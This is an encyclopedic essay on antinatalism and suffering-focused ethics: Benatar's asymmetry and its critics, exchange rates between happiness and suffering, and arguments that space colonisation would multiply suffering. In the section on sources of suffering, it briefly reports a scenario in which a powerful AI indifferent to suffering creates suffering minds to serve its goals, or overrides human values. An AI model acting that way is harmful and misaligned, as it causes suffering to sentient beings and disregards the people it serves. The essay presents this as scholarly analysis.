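# Antinatalist and suffering-focused arguments against a larger future population

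## The dispute over a larger future population

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies how the number of beings who will ever live, and the quality of their lives, affect the value of the world. Its most basic question is whether it is good, bad or neutral for more people, or more sentient beings of any kind (beings that can feel), to exist. Many philosophers and economists think more is better if the lives are good. Two groups of writers disagree. Antinatalists think it is morally wrong to bring sentient beings, or at least human beings, into existence. The best known of them, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that coming into existence always harms the one who exists. The other group worries about how much suffering the future may hold. Magnus Vinding thinks the greatest long-term risk is that humanity will greatly increase suffering, or fail to reduce it when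 it could. Brian Tomasik thinks space colonisation, the spread of Earth-originating life or machines to other planets and star systems, is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, warns that space colonisation may produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

### The case for more people

Public debate about population has focused mostly on costs such as food shortages and pollution. In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) tried to set out the benefits as well. Some are instrumental, meaning that extra people do things that improve other people's lives. Ord relies here on information goods, such as songs, inventions and scientific discoveries. Unlike a hammer, which serves one user, a song can serve everyone who wants to hear it, so it is worth more in a world with more people, which also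 has more songwriters. Ord concedes that returns diminish, since researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. The other benefit is the intrinsic value of the new lives to the people who live them. Ord thinks almost all people judge that the good in their lives outweighs the bad. He leaves open whether the benefits of a larger population exceed its costs overall.

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso are less reserved. The title of their book *After the Spike* (2025) refers to the shape of the human population on a long timeline, which climbs steeply and, if birth rates stay low, will fall just as steeply. They argue that such depopulation would be a loss and that it would be better for the population to level off. Talking to Oppenheimer (2025), in *Making the Case for People*, they gave two main reasons. The first is that progress comes from people. An antibiotic pill can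 be used only once, but everyone can use the germ theory of disease, and later researchers can improve it. Spears suggested that the world might still lack antibiotics if its population had stayed at the one billion of 1800. The second reason is that good lives are valuable apart from their usefulness. In the book they ask readers to imagine that half the people they know and love had never existed. Nobody in that world would notice the absence, but Spears and Geruso think we are right to be glad of the fuller world. They do not ask anyone to have a huge family, and they reject coercion.

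The decline they have in mind is some way off. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest UN projection, projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN demographers put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. Because the projected fall by 2100 is only about 100 million, the argument of *After the Spike* rests on what happens afterwards, which is highly uncertain. The demographer Samir KC extended one set of scenarios to 2300, and IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) reports a central result of about 4.2 billion people and a range of about 1 billion to more than 15 billion across scenarios. The central figure assumes that fertility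 settles at 1.75 children per woman.

Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, and many of them reason from expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a spacefaring civilisation would contain 10³⁵ happy lives, a figure used here only for illustration, then an action that raised the chance of getting there by one in a billion would add 10²⁶ happy lives in expectation. That is hundreds of trillions of times the number of people born so far, which is about 120 billion. Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concluded that making sure such a future can happen at all matters more than hastening it. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to one critic of expansion, accepts that worries about vast future suffering belong in any strategic discussion, but warns that people may take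 the sceptics too seriously and so delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

If the typical future life were miserable, or if the misery in the future outweighed the happiness, the enormous number of future lives would count against bringing that future about. Tomasik and Vinding accept the longtermist point about scale but dispute that the future's value would be positive.

### Better for whom?

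Ord asks readers to imagine that the British Isles, where fewer than a billion people have ever lived, had stayed empty while the rest of the world went on as usual. Ord thinks this would have been a great loss. But it is hard to name anyone who would have suffered it, because the islanders would never have existed to be worse off.

Philosophers use the two sides of the example to distinguish personal from impersonal value. Personal value is what is good or bad for a particular individual, as an islander's illness is bad for that islander. Impersonal value is what makes the world as a whole better or worse, and Ord's loss has to be of this kind. Someone who recognises only personal value can regret every illness and bereavement on the islands and still see nothing regrettable about the islands being empty.

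The simplest theory of impersonal value is the Total View, which holds that a population's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it. A new good life then always makes things better, unless it takes more value from other people's lives than it adds. Ord gives the case of a population a thousand times as large whose members have lives a hundredth as good. It contains ten times the total value (1,000 × 1/100 = 10), so the Total View ranks it as better, though many people would judge it worse. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in 1984, called this sort of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Ord replies in the theory's defence that intuitions about such large numbers are shaky, because we picture a trillion people much as we picture a billion, while a nearly worthless life is easy to picture. That seems a fair reason for caution about the judgment that the larger population is worse,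 but it doesn't show that the judgment is wrong.

Most people think that a couple who know their child would live in unrelieved agony have a duty not to conceive it, but hardly anyone thinks that a couple who know their child would be happy have a duty to conceive it. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Personal value offers a natural explanation, since the miserable child would exist to have a complaint, while a happy child who was never conceived would not. Knutsson and Vinding reason similarly in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, where they write that causing severe suffering leaves a victim, whereas failing to create good things leaves nobody harmed or wronged.

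The procreation asymmetry does not refute Spears and Geruso, though, because it concerns duties and their claim concerns what is better. Giving a kidney to a stranger does a great deal of good, but most people think nobody is obliged to do it. Similarly, a person can believe that an extra happy life would improve the world and deny that anyone must create it. Concluding from the asymmetry that a smaller population is no loss requires a further claim about the value of absent pain and pleasure. Benatar supplies one, the "basic asymmetry", which holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

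### Views that put suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering, especially severe suffering. Knutsson and Vinding acknowledge that its boundaries are vague. Some of these views consider only consequences, while others also include duties, rights or virtues. One version, from Ohlsson's 1979 Stockholm dissertation, absolutely prohibits benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would result in someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation.

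A suffering-focused thinker may well believe that happiness is good. The weaker suffering-focused views count happiness but give suffering more weight. Their appeal comes largely from comparing cases. If nobody helps a person who is starving or being tortured, something has gone terribly wrong, and the person feels it, whereas things seem fine if nobody gives a contented person a more intense pleasure. Knutsson and Vinding are tempted by a more radical idea, that nothing has positive value for its own sake. Ord sees empty islands as a loss, but they see empty space as flawless and think that adding to it could not improve it. They call this idea controversial and say that their other views do not depend on it. Still, I suspect that anyone arguing about population size will soon have to favor one of these two views of an empty place.

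Negative utilitarianism is the strictest of these views. It holds that an act is right if and only if no other available act would leave a smaller sum of suffering, so happiness doesn't count. In 2010 the philosopher Thomas Hurka pointed out that a negative utilitarian must create nothing rather than billions of ecstatically happy people if one of them would have a brief toothache. He called this absurd. Knutsson and Vinding answer that rival theories fare worse in equally abstract cases, and that nobody in the real world can create billions of happy people without grave risks. Hurka's example does seem to count against the strict view, but it has much less force against views that give priority only to severe suffering, since a brief toothache isn't severe.

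We can place positions between the Total View and negative utilitarianism by their exchange rate, which is how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If H is the total happiness in a possible future and S is the total suffering, in the same units, a traditional utilitarian ranks futures by H − S, someone with an exchange rate of k ranks them by H − kS, and a negative utilitarian ranks them by −S alone. A future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, all with equally strong feelings, has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. A traditional utilitarian would think this future superb, as would anyone whose k is below about ten billion, but a negative utilitarian would think it far worse than an empty universe.

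Such a future would also be an example of the s-risks that suffering-focused longtermists fear. An s-risk, or "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond what has occurred on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people who discuss humanity's prospects tend to picture either extinction or utopia, and so overlook futures in which civilisation survives and suffering grows enormously. Traditional utilitarians can share this worry with negative utilitarians, since they too have reason to want the 10²⁵ unhappy beings spared.

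### The writers and their organisations

Benatar, a South African philosopher, set out the case against procreation in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). The Ethics Centre retells a story from a *New Yorker* profile in which a colleague announced her pregnancy and pressed Benatar on whether the news made him happy. He replied only that he was happy for her.

Tomasik was a software engineer at Microsoft until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In March 2020 the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It explained that people had found the old name confusing and grandiose, and that it had kept "suffering" out of the new one because academics tend to associate the word with charity and activism (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The center now concentrates on s-risks from advanced AI, especially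 from conflict between powerful AI systems.

Vinding trained in mathematics at the University of Copenhagen and wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a think tank that Tomasik advises, in 2020. The center's main priority is s-risks, according to its *About us* page, because it thinks most sentient beings will probably live in the long-term future. It is also concerned with the suffering of wild animals from hunger, disease, predation and early death, and with digital minds, which are computer programs or simulated beings that might be able to feel.

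### Harm to each, or suffering in total

Benatar argues that being created harms each individual. If his argument is sound, it applies even to a single child with loving parents and an enviable life, and it does not depend on predictions about future centuries. In his view, a larger population is worse because more individuals are harmed in this way.

Suffering-focused longtermists argue from the total suffering a future would contain. They judge a birth by its net effect on that total, including its effects on animals, which could be an increase or a reduction. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) judged that space colonisation was more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Evidence could overturn this empirical judgment. Proof that spacefaring societies would be humane would remove much of Tomasik's worry without affecting Benatar's argument. Benatar's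 argument would fail if nearly every human being gained by being born, but that would not help the animals and digital minds that worry Tomasik.

Antinatalist and suffering-focused arguments also lead to different advice. In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, Vinding (2015) argued against antinatalism on the ground that humanity must engage with the world to minimise suffering. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Vinding (2021) distinguished the aim of reducing suffering for all sentient beings from the campaign to persuade people not to have children, and doubted that the campaign is a good way to achieve that aim.

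## Benatar's case that coming into existence is always a harm

Benatar has two main arguments that nobody gains by being born. The first compares existing with never existing, and he intends it to cover even the happiest possible life. The second is that human lives are much less good than people suppose. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar restated both arguments in reply to critics and conceded that the comparison alone does not establish antinatalism. In his view, the first argument shows that coming into existence is a harm, and the second shows that the harm is large.

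### Existing compared with never existing

The comparison rests on four premises:

1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. It is good for pain to be absent, even if nobody exists to enjoy the absence.
4. It is not bad for pleasure to be absent, unless somebody misses out on it.

Pain and pleasure stand in here for harms and benefits of every kind. Hardly anyone disputes what Benatar says about their presence. The controversy is over what he says about their absence, which is his basic asymmetry. Applied to a possible person X, the premises fill in four quadrants:

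| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Never existing has the advantage on pain, because no pain is better than some. Benatar thinks neither side has an advantage on pleasure. X's pleasures are good for X, but if X had never existed, nobody would have gone without them. Benatar concludes that never existing is better overall, because it is better in one respect and worse in none.

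Benatar means "good" and "not bad" as comparisons when he applies them to absent pain and absent pleasure. An absent pain has no value in itself, but it is better than a pain, and an absent pleasure that deprives nobody is no worse than a pleasure. He judges both outcomes by the interests of the person who exists in only one of them, and leaves aside whether that person would make the world better.

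A life with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain would ordinarily score 100 − 1 = 99 and never existing would score 0, making existence far better. Benatar rejects the 0 because scoring absent pleasure that way would make the 100 units of pleasure an advantage over never existing, and he denies that they are one. He instead compares pain with pain and pleasure with pleasure. Never existing avoids 1 unit of pain, and existing has no advantage to set against that, so he concludes that the life is a harm.

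Benatar's argument applies however much pleasure a life contains. The philosopher David Boonin imagined a Lucky Child who would have a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. Benatar replied that this child would be lucky compared with other children but not lucky enough to gain by existing. Brill (2012) remarked in *Sick and Healthy* that the argument seems to make a life a net harm even if its only bad feature is one pin-prick. The only exception is a life with no pain at all, and Benatar thinks we should be indifferent between such a life and never existing.

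### Why Benatar thinks the asymmetry is true

Benatar expects people to abandon the basic asymmetry once they see where it leads, so he defends it by arguing that it explains four other judgements. The first is the procreation asymmetry, which he calls the asymmetry of procreational duties. The second, prospective beneficence, is that it sounds odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not to refrain because the child would suffer. The third, retrospective beneficence, is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that the child never existed. The fourth is that we are sad about people who suffer in distant places, but do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands or planets.

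If absent pain is good and absent pleasure is not bad, all four judgments make sense. But not everyone shares them. Ord regards an empty British Isles as a great loss, and David Spurrett pointed to religious people and nationalists who think there is a duty to have children. Benatar answered that such people have children for the sake of God or the nation, while his claim is about duties owed to the children themselves. He could give Ord a similar answer, because the loss Ord describes is not a loss to any particular person.

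Benatar also offers an analogy between two people, Sick, who often falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly, and Healthy, who lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy never needs it and is no worse off without it. Benatar thinks pleasure is likewise good for those who exist, while its absence is no loss to those who never do. Brill objected that quick recovery is only a means to something else, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replied that the analogy needs a good whose absence deprives nobody, and that any existing person who lacked pleasure would be deprived. He added that the analogy mainly illustrates the asymmetry and that his case does not depend on it.

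### Rival explanations

Several critics think they can explain the same judgements without accepting Benatar's conclusion. Elizabeth Harman holds that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause enjoyment, which would explain why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no equally strong duty to create happy ones. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this unsatisfying because we have far more reason to save someone who would go on to enjoy decades of happiness than to create a new person who would enjoy just as many, though both acts cause enjoyment. Benatar can explain the difference, since death would deprive the existing person of those decades, while nobody is deprived if the new person is never created.

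Thaddeus Metz suggests that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this principle merely restates the judgement about duties. He adds that Metz needs further explanations for the other judgements and has none for our indifference to uninhabited planets.

Rivka Weinberg defends a version of the more natural explanation from personal value, on which only the miserable child would ever exist and so have interests that could be set back. Benatar replies that Weinberg considers only what happens when people fail in the two supposed duties. When people fulfil them, the happy child exists and benefits, while the miserable child does not exist and so gains nothing. Weinberg therefore has to explain why only failures count, and Benatar suspects that the explanation will reintroduce the basic asymmetry. Brown (2011), in *Better Never to Have Been Believed*,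 argues that the main asymmetry has a better explanation than Benatar's, on which existence is often no harm.

Benatar can explain all four judgements in the same way, which is an advantage. But a reader who has to abandon something could give up the indifference to empty planets more easily than the belief that a life of 100 pleasures and 1 pain is worth having. Benatar distrusts that belief because he thinks it is an unreflective intuition shaped by well-known biases. But his own case also starts from intuitions, and he has to show that they deserve more trust.

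### Whether the conclusion follows

Ben Bradley thinks the premises do not make sense together. In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010), he considers two standard definitions of "good". If it means "better than its absence", then pleasure, being good, is better than its absence, which Benatar denies for people who never exist. If it means "better than something indifferent", pleasure is again better than its absence, because an absent pleasure is at best indifferent. According to Draper, Benatar replies that pleasure is better than an absence that deprives someone, and that he never denied this.

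Bradley also considers whether Benatar could call pleasure and its absence incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. That would avoid the contradiction, but Bradley sees no reason why pain should be comparable with its absence in someone who never exists when pleasure is not.

The reason, according to Draper, is that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. On this view, Benatar's four premises are all true, but his conclusion does not follow, because the standards for ranking the outcomes depend on which outcome comes about. If Jane exists and has a very happy life, her pleasure counts and existing is better. If she never exists, the pleasure she would have had has no value, but the pain she would have had still counts against existing, so never existing is better. Benatar gets his result by applying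 only the standard common to both cases, the badness of pain. Draper gives the two sets of standards equal standing, and because they rank the outcomes differently, the outcomes are incomparable.

Draper prefers this method because it fits the common-sense judgement that a person with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. Benatar rejects that judgement, but he would still need an independent reason to ignore the standard on which Jane's pleasure counts.

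Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, similarly complains that Benatar judges pain from the standpoint of someone who exists and pleasure from the standpoint of no one. If we swapped the standpoints, the same reasoning would prove that any existence containing some pleasure is a benefit, however dreadful it is. Benatar answered an earlier charge of inconsistency from Harman by saying that the basic asymmetry is a claim about value, not logic, and that answer would apply here too. We could call absent pleasures bad, but we would then lose the four judgements that the asymmetry explains.

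Andreas Mogensen's objection is probably the hardest to answer, because it assumes very little that Benatar has not already granted. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) describes two lives that Davina might have, each with two periods. In one, her well-being is 1 in both periods and she never suffers. In the other, it is 5 and then −1. The life with some suffering seems clearly better, since it adds up to 4 and the painless life only to 2. Benatar thinks never existing is better than the life with some suffering, so it must also be better than the painless life. But he has said that we should be indifferent between never existing and the painless life.

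He could insist that 5 and −1 is no better than 1 and 1, but then a small pain would outweigh a much larger pleasure even within a single life. Or he could deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Neither reply is attractive. Mogensen thinks the mistake is to assume that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad.

### How good human lives are

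Benatar's quality-of-life argument does not depend on the basic asymmetry. It begins with the claim that people are poor judges of how well their lives are going. Most have an optimism bias, sometimes called Pollyannaism, which leads them to remember more good than bad and to expect too much of the future. They also adapt to misfortune, so their satisfaction drops at first but then climbs back to near its old level even if nothing has improved. And because they judge their lives against other people's, they tend to overlook the evils that everyone suffers.

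Benatar then lists what they leave out. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) gives a sample, from daily hunger, tiredness and itches through frustration and anxiety to grief and disease. Benatar also observes that the most intense pleasures are brief while the worst pains can last for years, so chronic pain has no pleasurable counterpart. In 2012 he cited a report that more than 116 million Americans had pain lasting weeks to years.

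Benatar judges the quality of human life against a perfect life. Brooke Alan Trisel objected that the standard should be something the laws of nature allow. Benatar compares his standard to marking a student's work out of 100, where full marks mean perfection but the pass mark can be lower.

Surveys of life satisfaction give a much happier picture, with most people saying they are happy. The psychologists Ed and Carol Diener titled a well-known paper on the subject *Most People Are Happy*. Saul Smilansky thinks such reports deserve a lot of weight, partly because people report more happiness in the countries where we would expect them to. Benatar accepts that nobody can be wrong about being in pain now, but thinks people can be quite wrong about how well their lives are going overall.

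Benatar argues that the differences between countries would appear even if everyone overestimated how good their lives are. If lives in two countries really rate 3 and 5 out of 10 and everyone adds 3, a survey would show 6 and 8, which ranks the countries correctly but overstates both levels. Trisel doubted the evidence for the optimism bias because psychologists often study American undergraduates. Benatar replied that Margaret Matlin and David Stang had found the same tendency in studies of many other groups, including children and mill-workers.

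Benatar gives good reasons not to take survey answers at face value. But the biases show only that people overestimate how good their lives are, not by how much, and someone who rates a good life as excellent still has a good life. Benatar allows that people can overestimate a life that is well worth continuing. He has to rely on the list of harms and the perfect standard to show that lives are bad, rather than just worse than people think. Readers who prefer a more attainable standard can accept everything he says about bias and still reach a milder verdict.

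Benatar also has a fallback argument from risk. Any child may suffer terrible pain, assault, serious illness or early death, so he compares having children to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at someone else. Smilansky noted that people accept considerable risks in their own lives. Benatar answered that they choose those risks, whereas nobody chooses to be born.

### From one birth to the whole population

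Benatar also has an argument based on the harm that new people do to others. In *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with David Wasserman, he argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain and death, and that humans are such a species, given how they treat one another and animals. Unlike the basic asymmetry, this "misanthropic" argument depends on how people behave, and would weaken if they became much kinder.

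If every new life is a harm, the best number of lives is zero, and according to Piller, Benatar believes this is true of every species. The abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for *Better Never to Have Been* includes the claim that it would be better if no new people came into existence and humanity died out. Benatar would prefer this to happen sooner because, other things being equal, there will be more suffering the longer sentient life continues. He means extinction through people dying without being replaced, and he does not favour killing anyone.

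A sudden end to births would cause suffering, because the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to produce food or nurse the sick. Benatar therefore considers a phased decline, in which people have fewer and fewer children, so that the final generation is small and suffers less. He thinks some moral theories might permit these births even though they harm the children. A theory that forbids harming some people to help others presumably would not permit them.

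Without relying on Benatar's premises, Nils Holtug argued that the procreation asymmetry favors extinction. Among billions of future people, he reasoned, a few would surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, but the others' happiness does not count in favor of creating them, extinction is better. Mogensen replies that this conclusion does not follow.

His example starts with one person at a welfare level of 5. On the view Holtug is discussing, adding two more people at 1 each is neither better nor worse. Now suppose the two newcomers would instead be at −1 and 5. That looks like an improvement on 1 and 1, since one newcomer loses 2 and the other gains 4. If adding nobody were better than adding people at −1 and 5, it would also be better than adding people at 1 and 1, which the view denies. So adding nobody is not better, even though one newcomer would be miserable.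 Happy lives can therefore cancel the badness of miserable ones without themselves making the world better. This reply will not persuade those who think no gain to one person can make up for another's misery, since they will not agree that −1 and 5 is an improvement.

Visser (2018), in the master's thesis *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth's Basket* at the University of the Witwatersrand, applies antinatalism to space colonisation. Enthusiasts such as Elon Musk have called colonisation life insurance for the species. Visser agrees that it could greatly prolong human existence, and wants international law to forbid it for that reason. The sun will eventually engulf the Earth, but scattered colonies could outlive the planet.

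Visser considers procreation a grave wrong but would not outlaw it, because a ban would require intrusive policing and forced abortions, and people would evade it anyway. A ban on settling space would burden hardly anyone, because very few people could ever expect to live there. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies forgoes at least 10¹³ potential lives, which he regarded as a loss. Visser regards the same delay as avoiding an enormous amount of harm. Since Visser sees existence itself as the harm, the objection applies even to colonies where people would live comfortably. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, also argues against advocates of Mars colonies that we should prefer extinction sooner rather than later, and says that this preference need not be misanthropic.

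### Whether death would be better than living on

Benatar denies that his argument implies pro-mortalism, the view that death is usually or always better than continued life. He argues that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, because people who exist have an interest in continuing to live, whereas nobody has an interest in beginning to exist. Death deprives people of whatever good their lives still held. Benatar later added that death may also be bad because it annihilates them.

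Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett challenged this by appealing to Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm us because the dead experience nothing. Benatar replied that they reach pro-mortalism only by adding the Epicurean view to his own, and that few people accept the Epicurean view.

Leak grants that death can be bad in both of the ways Benatar describes, but still argues that pro-mortalism follows. Whether death deprives someone overall depends on the balance of good and bad in the life that remained. Death is a loss if that balance would have been +100 and a relief if it would have been −100. Leak argues that if lives are as bad as Benatar says, the balance is negative for nearly everyone. Benatar acknowledges that a cheerful outlook can raise it, and Leak imagines one adding 30 to a life otherwise at −20. But Leak expects this to make the balance positive only for a few healthy,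 optimistic people in their prime.

Leak discusses annihilation using Frances Kamm's example of Limbo Man, who would choose to spend years in a coma just to postpone his end, though he would experience nothing extra. Leak argues that a slightly better life would be the wiser choice even if it ended sooner, and infers that annihilation is not bad enough to change the result. Leak is assessing whether death is good or bad for the person who dies, and does not recommend any action.

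Most of this relies on the quality-of-life argument, so Benatar could keep the basic asymmetry and take a less gloomy view of ordinary lives. He would then have to weaken his claim that coming into existence is a serious harm. He could also keep the gloomy view and insist that death is a very great evil, since the worse death is, the more suffering a life can contain and still be worth continuing. That would require a stronger case for the badness of annihilation than he has given so far.

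## Why suffering-focused longtermists expect space colonisation to multiply suffering

Whether a vast future in space would be good depends on how much happiness and suffering it would contain and how we should weigh one against the other. This section starts with how to weigh them, because two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether humanity should spread.

### Weighing happiness against suffering

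In a 2016 essay on astronomical suffering for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopia, some to great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and the worst to suffering on an unprecedented scale. They argue that making survival more likely is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds one's exchange rate, meaning the amount of happiness one thinks is needed to outweigh a unit of suffering.

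Suppose we expect 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 10, who counts one unit of suffering as heavily as 10 units of happiness, values this future at 100 − 10 = 90, so survival is good. Someone with a rate of 1,000 values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the same future is worse than none. Both accept the same forecast and differ only in how heavily they weigh suffering. The same calculation applies to space colonisation, using the happiness and suffering it would add.

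In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) describes Althaus's thought experiment for finding one's own exchange rate. You can create a world where 100 people suffer extremely and x others live in a utopia, and you name the smallest x for which you would create it. An answer of 1,000 suggests a rate of about 10, and 100,000 suggests about 1,000. Some people would refuse however large x was. They have no finite exchange rate, so even a ratio of a trillion to one would not persuade them to accept a future that added any extreme suffering.

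Vinding (2020) defends a view of this kind in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, partly by comparing torturing a person to entertain a crowd with torturing a person to save a crowd from worse torture. Vinding thinks that preventing greater suffering might justify torture but that no amount of entertainment could. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2023) adds that people who believe pleasure can always outweigh suffering rarely explain why. But the torture case is better evidence about what we may do to people than about which worlds are better, because someone could refuse to torture anybody for a crowd's pleasure and still think that a world with billions of happy people and one victim is better than an empty one.

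Critics of negative utilitarianism use a thought experiment that compares a paradise of a trillion people, each extremely happy apart from 1 unit of mild suffering, with a small hell of a million people who each suffer 100,000 units. The paradise contains 10¹² units of suffering and the hell only 10¹¹, so a negative utilitarian has to prefer the hell.

Vinding finds that result unacceptable too, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* argues that it follows only if mild sufferings can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. Lexical views deny this. They give extreme suffering absolute priority, just as words are sorted in a dictionary by their first letter before their second, so they rank the hell as worse however many people live in the paradise. Vinding also asks critics to check that the "slight bad" is a moment that feels bad overall, not merely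 a dip from 100 units of pleasure to 99.

Vinding then reverses the example by supposing that the trillion people never suffer and are perfectly blissful, except that each spends a moment at 99 units of happiness instead of 100. Raising them all to 100 for that moment would add 10¹² units, so a traditional utilitarian would have to approve of creating the million people in hell if that were necessary to do it. This conclusion seems at least as bad as the one the critics object to, since nobody in the blissful population needed help.

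Lexical views also have problems. They imply that an empty universe is better than a paradise of a trillion people if even one of them suffers extremely, and they have to draw a line between extreme suffering and slightly milder suffering, no amount of which could be as bad. No interstellar civilisation could be guaranteed free of extreme suffering, so people who hold such a view can oppose creating one while knowing little about the future, whereas everyone else needs a forecast of how it would turn out.

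### What ratio to expect

Althaus and Gloor think the future's expected ratio of extreme happiness to extreme suffering is greater than one, and plausibly much greater, if the two are weighed equally. This is a large concession, because by their own rule anyone who weighs the two equally should want humanity to survive.

Althaus and Gloor qualify this by saying that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures. If there were ten equally likely futures, nine with a net value of −1 and one with a net value of +1,000, the average would be about +99, but the typical future would be bad. They also report that some prominent effective altruists privately put the ratio at a million to one. They think this is far too high, because such a lopsided forecast leaves hardly any room for surprises.

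Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, is more pessimistic, despite giving equal weight to a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering. Anthis scored arguments on both sides and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. Anthis recommends taking these subjective scores with "golf balls of salt", but they show that someone can doubt the value of expansion without weighting suffering much more heavily than happiness. Optimists can be tentative too. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit said only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

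### Where the suffering would come from

Tomasik first argues that colonisation could spread wild-animal suffering. Settlers might terraform other planets, making them habitable for life from Earth, or enthusiasts might send out microbes to seed life around distant stars. Either could eventually fill new worlds with animals, most of which would die painfully and soon after birth if evolution went as it has here. The philosopher David Pearce has instead proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on alien planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found any such animals, and doubts that people would pay for the missions unless they also wanted to mine the planets. But Tomasik also suspects that terraforming will hardly matter, because it would take thousands of years, while digital minds, which don't need a habitable planet, should arrive much sooner.

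Digital minds could suffer in simulations. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, including the short-lived animals it produces, and other people might simulate nature because they find it beautiful. Rival powers planning a war might simulate huge numbers of battles in enough detail that the soldiers in them could feel pain.

Tomasik's "suffering subroutines" are small programs inside larger systems, such as reinforcement learners, which improve through reward and penalty. Some of these programs might resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer, and an advanced economy might run enormous numbers of them because they are useful. Althaus and Gloor worry in particular about a powerful AI with no concern for suffering, which would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goals even slightly. All of this assumes that programs can feel. If they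 can't, simulations and subroutines would add no suffering, and most of the predicted suffering would not occur.

Althaus and Gloor add extortion as another possible source of suffering. If one faction is compassionate and its rival is not, the rival can threaten to create suffering unless it gets its way. Anthis notes that factions might deter such threats by committing in advance never to give in, and that threats that succeed may rarely have to be carried out.

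Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each of these scenarios is unlikely, the chance that at least one will happen may be fairly high. With five independent scenarios at 10 per cent each, for example, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. The real scenarios are not independent, because several need both sentient software and people who don't care about it, so the figure is lower. The same arithmetic applies to the many ways a future could turn out happy.

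Many people would reply that hardly anyone wants suffering, so good values and better technology will get rid of it. Gottlieb makes this case with factory farming, which exists because people want cheap meat, not because they enjoy hurting animals. Meat grown from cells could meet that demand without the suffering, and space settlers would have a strong reason to develop it because raising cattle in a space colony is impractical. Gottlieb does not claim that this would remove other kinds of suffering. It is hard to see a similar fix for an accurate simulation of animal life, where the suffering is part of what scientists are trying to reproduce.

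Pearce hopes that genetic engineering will one day make all sentient life incapable of suffering. Vinding discusses Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher with rare mutations who appears unable to feel pain and reports never having been anxious or depressed. He accepts that Pearce's goal may be possible but notes that Pearce himself sees humanity's values, not its technology, as the main obstacle. Tomasik doubts that human values will determine what happens, since competition or a badly designed AI could override them.

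Accidental happiness may also seem as likely as accidental suffering, since indifferent machines that can create miserable subroutines can create happy ones too. Althaus and Gloor admit this and give two answers. First, anyone who gives suffering more weight will still count equal amounts of happiness and suffering as a loss. Second, they argue that what people value is complex, so far more arrangements of matter would amount to something terrible than to something we would treasure. The second answer is plausible if a good life needs friendship, projects and a history, but much less plausible if pleasure is enough, because a simple pleasure need not be harder to produce than a simple pain.

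The astronomer Milan Ćirković similarly complains in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that critics ignore the upside of simulations. He thinks this upside would balance the harm even on the most suffering-averse theories. He is wrong about negative utilitarianism, which gives the upside no weight, but his point is fair against anyone with a moderate exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

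### War between colonies

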